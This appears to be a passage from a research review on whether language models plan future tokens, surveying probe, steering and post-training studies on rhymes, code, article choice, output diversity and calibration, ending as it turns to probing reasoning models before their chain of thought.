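One control is a context-only predictor, which receives information about the situation but not the model's states. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) gives an example from agents that write a plan and then carry out household tasks in a text-based environment. A probe on the agents' hidden states predicted a measure of the plan's influence, which drops quickly after the first action. The probe achieved an R² of 0.847, compared with 0.575 for a predictor given only the number of actions taken so far. The probe also explained much of the variation that the number of actions did not.

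*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared probes with a guess based only on how common each token is. On ordinary text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than this guess. They did far better on rhyming couplets, where the second rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break. Probes at the line break beat probes at positions inside the second line, even though those positions are closer to the rhyme and follow more of the text. In the Gemma-3 family, the accuracy gap between the line break and the first position after it grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

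Predictability alone can't easily explain this pattern, because a reader who has seen more of the line should guess the rhyme at least as well. But the first line's last word already determines the sound of the rhyme, and Ma and Rui note that the model may copy information about that word to the line break without using it there. Steering experiments can test whether the model uses the information at the line break.

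A transformer computes its states from the text, so the states can't contain information about the future that the text lacks. A strong enough context-only predictor, such as a copy of the model, would therefore always match the best possible probe. Comparing a probe with a weaker predictor can show that the model has already worked out something that isn't obvious from the text.

A second control is to compare the models only at positions where their later words have equal entropy. The nucleus-sampling thresholds in the RLHF study served a similar purpose, but they matched diversity over whole sets of answers rather than at each position. RLHF answers can be varied overall and still contain long fixed phrases, where a probe will do well.

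Uncertainty also depends on how much a model has already written. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token, or roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among. It usually fell as the text grew longer, in both base models and assistants, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. Replacing the model's earlier text with random tokens made the branching factor jump, but it fell again as the model continued. A fair comparison therefore has to use matched models and measure them at the same positions in their output.

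A third control is to swap models, but the cross-test by Li, Shi and colleagues is hard to interpret because it changed the states and the text together. They suggest that RLHF states may contain a subset of the information in base states, but RLHF text may also just be easier to predict from any model's states. Comparing both models' states on the same RLHF text would be more informative, though the RLHF model would still have an advantage because the text was sampled from probabilities computed from its own states.

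The base model may also do badly because the text is unfamiliar. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested whether a base model's token probabilities could indicate when the corresponding reasoning model was right. For five Qwen3 models, they were a poor guide, much worse than how often the reasoning model's answers agreed with each other. The paper suggests that long reasoning texts are too unlike the base model's training data. If a probe on a base model fails on such text, this doesn't show that the reasoning model has a plan the base model lacks.

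Finally, researchers can give every model the same fixed text. *LightMTP* (2026) did this to compare models trained to predict one token at a time with models trained to predict several, using the same positions in a collection of educational web pages for every probe. The models trained to predict several tokens held more information about nearby future tokens, although one variant held less than the one-token model about tokens 12 or more positions ahead. A probe can thus detect the effect of a training objective when the text is held constant. But a model reading a web page is predicting somebody else's words, so this control may miss states that appear only when the model is writing.

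A useful compromise is to show both models text that the trained model wrote. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gave base models and their RL-trained versions the same RL-written solutions to mathematics problems. The two models' next-token probabilities differed most at the first two positions and stayed close afterwards. When the researchers made the base model start with the RL model's opening, the base model achieved most of the RL model's gain in accuracy.

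This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly changed how the model opened its answer, and that the base model could already continue from there. If so, any difference in plans would have to appear mostly in the choice of opening. However, small differences can accumulate. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, which means the RL model gives a typical solution of its own about 150 times the probability the base model does.

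### What each training stage contributes

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't separate the effects of imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning. Some developers now publish a checkpoint from each stage, and these checkpoints suggest that imitation often narrows a model's output more than reward does.

Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor in a public RLHF pipeline on a story-writing task. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, reduced it from 4.05 to 2.35. Further training then reduced it to 2.17, whether by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, or by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Supervised fine-tuning thus accounted for about 90% of the total drop. But in OLMo-2, DPO had a larger effect than supervised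 fine-tuning in the 13-billion-parameter model and a smaller one in the 7-billion-parameter version.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared several versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version was first trained to imitate reasoning by two other models, while the Instruct version was trained on more varied examples. RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

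| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning had little effect on diversity on average, even though these runs used no KL penalty. But the Think version had already lost most of its diversity by that stage, so there was less left to lose. On grade-school mathematics, 49% to 61% of the RL-Zero models' first answers were correct, compared with 93% for Think, so their behaviour may have changed less. The effect could still be large on particular tasks, and in the Instruct version reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on the same mathematics problems.

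In a simpler experiment, the stages of post-training had opposite effects. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked successive versions of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 to pick a word. The base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After imitation training, it was the most common answer, at 14%, but DPO reduced its share to 7% and reinforcement learning to 2%. Comparing only the first and last versions would show a rise from 0% to 2% and miss the peak in between.

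These results weaken the case that repeated phrases are evidence of intentions created by reward. Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict text, so by step 2 of the argument it gives the model a source to describe. A model that repeats itself because its training examples were uniform may be predicting a narrow corpus well.

Fewer studies probe a model after each stage of training. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a list that paired names with tasks, added distracting text, and then asked for one person's task. A probe on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 recovered the correct answer with 79% accuracy in the base model and 95% after imitation training, and its accuracy then levelled off through DPO and reinforcement learning. The model's own errors fell from 194 out of 400 to 58 after imitation training,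 then only to 48 by the end. The answer was the next word and was already in the prompt, so this test measures recall more than planning. Some of the code and records behind these figures are not public.

Their work also shows why a probe trained on one version of a model may fail on another. While a related model was trained on a coding reward, the accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model fell from 86% to 71%. The accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79%, so about half of the apparent loss came from a mismatch between the old probe and the new states. Someone using only the original probe could conclude that reinforcement learning had destroyed information that was still there in a different form.

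Different stages of post-training can also change the overall shape of the states in opposite directions. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that imitation and DPO increased the effective number of dimensions that Tülu 3.1's states occupied, while reinforcement learning reduced it. A comparison of the base and final models would show only the net change.

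### Entropy and calibration after reasoning RL

Base models seem to need some information about their own answers before writing them. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. For example, when their confidence was 70%, they were right about 70% of the time.

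The proposed explanation is that a miscalibrated model could still reduce its pretraining loss. For example, if a model were 70% confident on questions it answered correctly only 60% of the time, it could reduce its loss by giving its most likely answer less probability. It has to start adjusting at the first token, so it needs some estimate of what its answer will be. Nakkiran and colleagues proved only part of this mechanism, but its predictions held. Calibration failed when base models reasoned at length before answering, presumably because they couldn't estimate their conclusions in advance. It also generally failed in instruction-tuned models, whatever the style of answer.

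Reward for correct answers gives a model a reason to abandon calibration. Suppose a model can't do better than a 70% chance that answer A is right and a 30% chance that B is. The prediction loss is lowest if the model writes A 70% of the time. If it writes A with probability q, its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest when q is 1. The reward-trained model should always write A, though A is still right only 70% of the time. A KL penalty softens this but need not prevent it. With β at 0.1, the optimal probability of A is already 99%.

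Measurements of reasoning RL fit this account. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on competition mathematics. Accuracy improved, but average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the model was often confident when wrong. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that larger falls in entropy were associated with worse calibration. Entropy also fell on the text of the prompts, which the model had not written, and fell faster for prompts like those used in training.

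Entropy falls by different amounts in different runs. In one search agent that Verma trained, it fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that others fitted to such runs, R = −a·exp(H) + b, where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants for the run. Under this formula, performance peaks at b − a, when entropy reaches zero. A model whose answers vary less can also miss solutions. After reinforcement learning, Tülu 3.1 solved more competition problems than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256.

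After such training, the probability a model assigns to an answer no longer reliably predicts whether the answer is right. This supports part of the original argument, since reward has changed what the output probabilities mean. But the model could still represent the 70% figure internally as an estimate of success, which probes on reasoning models are designed to detect. Its internal states could also still accurately predict its own answers.

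### How far ahead probes can read

A plan for an essay or a proof would have to extend well beyond the next few tokens. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), early probes recovered predictions about four tokens ahead, and only from some layers. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a whole paragraph from a model's states at the paragraph break before it. They used a million texts written by Llama 3.2 3B Instruct.

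One method copied the states at the paragraph break into a fresh run of the model with no other text, then had the model generate text. Another trained a linear map from the states to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, which a separate decoder turned back into words. The first method scored 0.43 for similarity to the real paragraph, and the second scored 0.55. Text generated without any information scored 0.20. Given only the first five tokens of the real paragraph, the model scored 0.50, so the states at the break were about as useful for predicting the paragraph as its first five tokens.

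The methods mostly recovered the subject. The linear map produced text in the right general area or closer for 76% of paragraphs, but matched moderately specific details in only 3%. The copied states matched such details in 15%. Results for an outline of the whole document were weaker still. Predictability may partly explain even the success with subjects, because the prompts described the topics to cover and the uninformed baseline never saw those prompts. A predictor that read only the prompt would have been a stricter comparison.

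The researchers also checked when the next topic became readable, using Gemma-2-9B and 20 pairs of topics. Similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model plans only a fairly short way ahead and forms its plan for a paragraph when it reaches it. But a transformer can look back at its instructions at any time, so it may not need to store the next topic while writing the current paragraph. A weak signal at one position also doesn't rule out a plan stored across several earlier positions.

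Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided supervised probes because a probe's score depends partly on what the probe itself can learn. They compressed groups of internal states into a small set of codes and counted how often codes for the prompt occurred together with codes for later decisions. These counts give an estimate of mutual information, which is zero when the later decision is always the same, even though a probe could predict that decision with high accuracy. The compression discards detail, so they compared values only within each experiment.

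In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, the information in the prompt's states about later decisions fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. It declined much less when the task was to find a path through a graph. On short paths, the states held more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, perhaps because the model worked backwards from the goal. How far ahead the states contain information therefore depends on the task, and a model whose states contain little about later tokens in ordinary prose may still plan further ahead on other tasks.

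Each graph had two correct paths and one decoy. Before a model wrote one correct path, its states held more information about the other correct path than about the decoy. For models trained to predict one token at a time, the ratio was 7.6 on short paths and 1.45 on long ones. These models never received any reward, so prediction training alone had produced states that contained information about several steps ahead and about a path the model did not take. However, the measurement was made before the model had written any of its path, and a person with a firm habit of planning might also still be weighing both routes at that point. To test whether the model then settles on one path, researchers would have to repeat the measurement after the first step and check whether the unused path still influenced what the model wrote.

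## Steering planned words in base and post-trained models

Steering experiments change a model's internal states while it runs. They can show whether the model uses the information about later words that probes find in those states. Many of these experiments use rhyme because the sound and position of a rhyming word are predictable, and researchers can check whether the several words before it lead up to it.

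### Two rhymes before the line begins

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial assistant from Anthropic. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how it chose the rhyme, they trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to approximate much of the model's computation with 30 million features. Each feature is inactive on most text, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a particular word or sound.

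The model represented the rhyme at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for the rhyming words "rabbit" and "habit". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to write "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

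Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. The "rabbit" features had helped to produce "like" by activating features that usually precede a comparison, and with the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model dropped the comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, the team injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. Some of these lines led up to the new word well, such as one about bookshelves "vibrant and green", while others added it at the end without preparation, such as one about a bot named Claude that "tried to be helpful and green".

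Researchers call it forward planning when an earlier state causes a later word, and backward planning when that state also shapes the words in between. These correspond to the control and preparation tests, respectively.

The Haiku study shows that both can happen in a post-trained model, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they present are successes. They studied only the post-trained model, so their results can't show whether its base model did the same.

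### Rhyme families in 23 open models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs much less compute and no transcoder. They applied it to 23 openly available models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They tested both the base model and the instruction-tuned version (trained further to follow instructions) in every case but one, where the developer had not released a base model.

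To steer a model from one rhyme to another, say from "wing" to "light", the researchers ran it on 85 first lines with each rhyme and averaged its internal states at the end of the line. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages, slightly enlarged:

s = 1.5 × (average state for "light" rhymes − average state for "wing" rhymes).

They added this vector at a single position, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and let the model write the second line. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with steering it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme with steering about as often as they produced the correct one without it. The clear exceptions were two small base models that also rhymed poorly without steering.

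The researchers measured preparation by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to fill in the missing word. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", a model may well supply "trick", even though nothing in the prompt now calls for a rhyme with "brick". A model that wrote its line to lead up to the rhyme should return to that rhyme more often than chance, and every model did. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

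Instruction-tuned models generally scored higher than base models on these measures, and larger models scored higher than smaller ones. Maar and colleagues suggest that post-training may strengthen planning, but the difference between base and instruction-tuned models has two other possible explanations. First, instruction-tuned models rhyme more often, and all the planning measures rise with rhyming ability. Second, a base model may not treat the prompt as a request for a rhyme, in which case it would have no rhyme to plan.

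The other explanation is that each model completed its own lines. Instruction-tuned models usually concentrate their probability on fewer words. If a base model and its tuned version each write a line that leads up equally well to "night" as the most likely ending, the base model might still complete its line with "night" 60% of the time and the tuned version 90%. Having one fixed model complete both sets of lines would remove this problem.

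In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the team traced much of the effect to two attention heads. They recorded what these heads produced under steering and inserted it into an unsteered run. In the couplet about the brick house, the unsteered model favoured "every trick" over "sun and rain" by 2.60 in log odds. Steering reversed this to 5.48 in favour of "sun and rain", and the two heads alone moved it to 4.61. They therefore recovered

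(4.61 + 2.60) / (5.48 + 2.60) = 89%

of the effect. Across the four couplets that the team analysed, the figure ranged from 59% to 93%. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they had a significant effect on the output at only a few points, usually late in the line. The model may therefore be looking up the rhyme when it needs it, and not following a plan that governs the whole line.

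Steering towards a particular word worked less well than steering towards a rhyme. Steering between "night" and "light", which rhyme, changed a word's frequency by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. These models seem to represent the rhyme before a specific word. That doesn't rule out an intention, since a poet can also decide on a rhyme before choosing the word.

### Plans and rival plans in code

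*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* applies a stricter definition to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B. A feature counts as planning only if it meets two criteria. First, one of the tokens it most directly promotes must appear later in the model's output (the target). Second, suppressing the feature early must change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the target, and remove the target from the output. If suppression removes the target only when applied immediately before it, the researchers call the behavior improvisation.

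One of their examples is a program that sorts a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. The instruction-tuned model wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where the "1" selects the second item. When the model was about to write the comma after "marks", a feature for the later "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The model therefore wrote the comma partly in preparation for the "1".

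The researchers applied the method to 60 programming problems that the instruction-tuned model had solved. The method classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. Many of the others were ambiguous, for instance because the target token was already in the prompt or because suppression made the model write nonsense. The base model solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones.

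If the base model's six failures had fallen at random among the 24 problems, the chance that all six would be planning problems is about 1.3%. The gap is therefore probably real, but the base model may not be worse at planning itself. Problems that call for planning may be harder, and the researchers selected problems that the tuned model could solve, so the base model could at best match it.

Looking inside the base model is more informative. In one problem, the program had to calculate the nth tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers:

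T(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2) / 6.

For n = 5, this gives 35. The instruction-tuned model wrote the correct formula, and features for the "2" in (n + 2) were already active when it opened the first bracket. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a rule that adds 1 to the previous number, which gives 5. (The paper's appendix lists the suppressed token as "1", which is also in the formula.)

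The base model had features for the same "2", but it also had features for a minus sign. It wrote 1 + 2(n − 1), which gives 9. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. So the base model already had a state that could lead to the right answer, but a competing state determined what it wrote. In the instruction-tuned model, the researchers found only the correct plan.

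The paper concludes that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. Another of its examples, in which the model had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number (1, 2 and 3 become 321), fits this conclusion less well. The instruction-tuned model planned to sort the digits. The base model planned towards "max", the name for the largest item in a list, and had no competing plan that would have worked. Suppressing the sorting plan in the tuned model made it pick out the largest single digit, the same mistake the base model made. Here tuning seems to have added a target that the base model lacked, though the base model could already plan towards others.

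### Nouns that determine the article before them

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) also require both control and preparation, but test them over a shorter distance. They gave Qwen3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model needs some information about the noun that follows.

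All the models were good at choosing "a", the more common article. Models with 14 billion parameters or more also reliably chose "an" where it was correct, while the two smallest always wrote "a". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting were active before the article. Suppressing such features made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five in cases that a model had got wrong sharply raised the probability of "an", even in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The medium-sized models therefore seem to have had the right mechanism but activated it too weakly.

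One objection is that a feature for accounting might promote "an" directly, because the two often occur together. The researchers tested this by changing the planning features while holding all the others fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through other features, including some that promote an article.

A model that only forecasts the text would need the same mechanism. Suppose it gives "accountant" a probability of 0.7 and "bookkeeper" a probability of 0.3. The probability of "an" is then

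0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The earlier formula for the detective story applies here, with nouns in place of endings. If an experimenter strengthens the model's representation of "accountant", the probability of "an" rises. The task is a clear case of control and preparation, but a model can pass it whether that representation is an intention or a forecast.

Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme. When they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another, the new rhyme appeared about 40% of the time, which is good evidence that these features control the rhyme.

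The test for preparation used second lines that the model had written with and without steering. The last words of these lines were cut off, and the steered model finished both sets. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from each. Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, but the new words didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach.

The traced features suggest how a model can rhyme without preparing. Features that detect the approaching end of the second line make the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its sound. The larger models did prepare for some short phrases. Strengthening a feature for "night" or "dream" while a model continued a children's story sometimes made it write "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the preceding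 words to fit it.

### Information that a model carries but does not use

Hanna and Ameisen argue that researchers shouldn't infer plans from probes alone. A probe could predict the later output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although this task requires no planning.

They also asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the state at the end of the prompt. In one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at almost every layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced the state at that position, in every layer, with the state from a prompt that had produced a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time and usually kept the original one.

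The information at the probed position did not determine the animal by itself. The model could still attend to the rest of its prompt, so the choice may depend on several positions together. There was also little sign that the model prepared for a particular animal, since a phrase like "a small, curious" could introduce almost any animal.

Ma and Rui found a similar gap for the rhymes that their probes had recovered at the line break. To test whether the models used this information, they copied states from a run whose first line ended in a word such as "dread" into one whose first line ended in "doom". The table shows how often the second line then took the new rhyme, for four of their 14 models.

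| Model | State changed at the last word | State changed at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the state at the line break. In its early layers, the last word of the first line controlled the rhyme, but around layer 30 this control moved to the line break. Five attention heads carried most of the information, and copying their outputs alone had about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer. Each figure in the table comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples per pair, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large for sampling error to explain, and steering vectors gave the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

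Steering at "doom" changes the model's record of a word it has already read. This could disrupt the rhyme even if the model improvised the next line and looked back for the sound only when it reached the last word. The effect therefore shows that the model uses the record, but not that it has planned anything. The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound of its own, although the state there might only be a copy of the earlier sound.

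### Why estimates of planning differ

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in the models they tested, starting from 1 billion parameters, whereas Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even at 14 billion. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* found no evidence that Gemma-2-2B had planned the rhyme when it completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit".

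The studies partly disagree because they test for different things. In the work on 23 models, a shift from one rhyming sound to another is enough to count as planning. The stricter criteria require a feature for the exact word, and suppressing that feature must change the words that lead up to the planned word. A model that represents the rhyming sound throughout the line but picks the word only at the end would show planning in the work on 23 models without meeting the stricter criteria.

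The two teams also measured preparation differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, stopped steering and compared the result with chance, so even a slight tendency to lead up to the rhyme would count as preparation. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model supplied the last word. Strong steering could produce the new rhyme after almost any line, which would hide a modest amount of preparation. Both teams tested Qwen3 models, so the choice of models can't fully explain their disagreement.

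Steering can also fail because of the intervention used, so a failure is weak evidence that a model has no plan. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried six ways of redirecting rhymes in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, and all six failed, including some that injected transcoder features. Jacopin succeeded by first searching for features that promote whole words, then suppressing those for the natural rhyme and injecting one for a different rhyme. In one verse, this raised the probability of "around" from about 1 in 20 million to 46%. Steering vectors were among the six methods that failed, but Maar and colleagues got them to work in nearly all their models by searching for the best layer and position in each.

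The intervention in Jacopin's study worked only at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word. The revised version of the paper reports that the same change at the line break has no effect in these models. The experiment therefore shows control over the next word, but it can't show preparation, because the model had no words left to write before the rhyme.

Size explains only some of the remaining variation. Steering at the line break worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, but replacing the state there had almost no effect in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. That model relies on the last word of the first line to rhyme, so a model can write good couplets without a separate plan at the line break.

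### Rival words and forced mistakes

The settling and outcome-sensitivity tests are harder to apply to these experiments because few of the experiments were meant to measure commitment. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, and Williams counts this kind of overlap against commitment. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

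That alone doesn't show that the model was undecided. A person who has decided to take the train may still know the time of the next bus. To test whether "habit" influenced the line while "rabbit" was still in place, an experimenter could suppress only "habit" and see whether the probabilities of the words in between change. If the model has settled on "rabbit", suppressing "habit" should make little difference.

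The tetrahedral-number problem gives a clearer result. In the base model, the rival plan determined the answer, and removing it changed the formula. The instruction-tuned model had only one plan at the same point. This is consistent with post-training making the model more settled, but it is only one problem, and the poem shows that a post-trained model can still have rival targets active at once.

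Jacopin argues that even small base models commit irrevocably to a word. Once the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B had favoured a rhyme, injecting a contradictory feature in the last few layers did not change the output, even at twice the original strength. However, this happens while the model computes a single token, and a plan has to last from one word to the next. The experiment shows only that later layers don't reverse an earlier choice. Jacopin also acknowledges that this may be a general property of transformers, because each layer adds to a running total and rarely cancels what is already there.

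The experiments most relevant to outcome-sensitivity make a model continue from a wrong word. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the wrong article, as in "Someone who handles financial records is a", where the expected noun is "accountant". The best models still wrote the expected noun 30% to 40% of the time, even though it didn't fit the article.

They did the same with verbs, using problems about how many animals remained after some had left. When three dogs remained, for example, they made the sentence continue with "there is". The smaller models still gave the right number, but the models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters often wrote "1" instead, to agree with the verb.

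The larger models showed the most planning, since they normally chose the verb to fit the coming number, yet they were more likely to change the number when the verb was forced. This is the opposite of what one would expect if larger models had firmer intentions. They used the forced verb as evidence about what comes next, much as a forecaster would use the alibi in the detective story. The smaller models showed little planning and probably kept the right number because they calculated it only when they reached it.

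Returning to a target is therefore weak evidence of an intention if the prompt lets the model work out the target again. The results also vary between models. Maar and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys were left after someone lost four out of seven. Steering at the question mark changed both the verb and the answer, with the model writing "is" in 93% of runs and "1" in 58%. When they forced the word "is" without steering, the model never answered "1", so the verb alone did not account for the changed answer.

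A couplet would be a better test, because the first line leaves the last word of the second open. An experimenter could wait until the "rabbit" features were active, force the model to begin the second line with "His hunger was a powerful", and see whether it returned to "rabbit" or switched to "habit". Suppressing the stored "rabbit" features after the forced words would also help. If the model then stopped returning to "rabbit", it must have been relying on its earlier choice.

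The other half of the test is whether a model stops using the means once it has achieved the outcome. Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the features that signal the approaching end of a line, and models rhymed more than two tokens early on average. Some then kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". The experimenters kept the features artificially strong throughout, so the models could not turn them off, and the extra rhymes don't show that the models failed to detect that the rhyme was complete.

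### What post-training changes

Several of these results come from base models. Steering at the line break worked in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The base version of Gemma 2 2B planned towards particular tokens in code. In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen report that base Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters chose "an" correctly slightly more often than their instruction-tuned versions, but the tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" in the counting problems. They attribute this to training data, since the article task resembles ordinary text and instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics.

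A model can therefore have states that control later words and prepare for them before it has received any reward. Finding such states in a post-trained model doesn't support step 5 of the argument, which treats them as intentions because of how the model was trained. Post-training may still change which targets a model represents, how strongly it represents them, or whether competing targets remain active.

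The mathematics of the KL penalty shows how reward could make one plan dominate without creating a new one. Suppose a base model follows a correct plan 40% of the time and a rival plan 60% of the time, and only the correct plan earns a reward of 1. If β is 0.25, the optimal policy multiplies the weight of the correct plan by e⁴, or about 55. The share of the correct plan becomes

(0.4 × 55) / (0.4 × 55 + 0.6) = 97%.

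The competing plan almost disappears, as it did in the tetrahedral-number problem, although both plans were present from the start. Training the model to imitate correct solutions could have the same effect. None of these studies can distinguish between the two explanations, because the researchers compared only the base model with the finished version.

There is still reason to expect reinforcement learning to encourage preparation more than training on existing text does. When a model trains on existing text and wrongly favours "a" before "accountant", the loss on that token rises, but the text then supplies "an", so the model predicts the noun after the correct article. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from the "a" it wrote, and a poor choice can reduce the reward for the whole answer. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained on their own output may therefore face more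 pressure to plan. Testing this would require checkpoints from immediately before and after reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and interventions on both.

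## What reasoning models encode before they write the answer

A reasoning model often writes thousands of tokens, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Reasoning RL rewards the model according to that answer. A state that encodes the answer before the chain begins would represent text much further ahead than a state that encodes the last word of a rhyming line. The model can also store plans in the chain as well as in its states, by writing down what it is going to do and reading it back later.

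Researchers have probed early states for the length of the response, the final answer, a choice of action, and whether the answer will be correct. A state that encodes an answer or an action could be a forecast or an intention. A state that encodes correctness is more likely to be an estimate of success, which a model could make without having chosen anything.

### Properties of the whole response

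In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested four chat models, none of them reasoning models, and their base models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used small neural probes to predict six properties of a model's response from its internal states at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything: the response's length, the number of steps in a mathematics solution, the animal it would add to a story, the option it would choose after explaining itself, whether it would be right about an exam question, and whether it would be right about a factual claim.

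The probes beat random guessing on all six properties. Their predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the real values in the chat models and more weakly in the base models. They could predict the other four properties in both kinds of model. Dong and colleagues infer that pretraining produces plans for what a response will say, while plans for its structure also need fine-tuning.

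However, the base models saw worked examples in their prompts and the chat models saw plain instructions, so the models differed in their prompts as well as their training. Random guessing is also a weak baseline. A question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem calls for a long answer whoever writes it, and a sum with many quantities takes many steps. The probes may have detected how complex the question was, and length is easier to predict from complexity alone when a chat model writes in a regular style.

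Dong and colleagues did not test whether the states they probed affect the response. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the state at the end of the prompt, the model's choice of animal rarely changed.

Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later points in the response. Accuracy fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. They suggest that models first outline a response, then concentrate on local wording, then return to the outline. But they had trained the probes on states at the end of the prompt, so accuracy may have fallen only because the models encoded the same information differently later on. It may have recovered because most of what remains of a nearly finished response is easy to predict.

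### Answers and actions before the chain

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five instruction-tuned models yes-or-no questions that involved spotting anachronisms, checking logical deductions, judging social behaviour or deciding whether statements about sports were plausible. The probe read the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:", and predicted the answer the model would give after its chain of thought.

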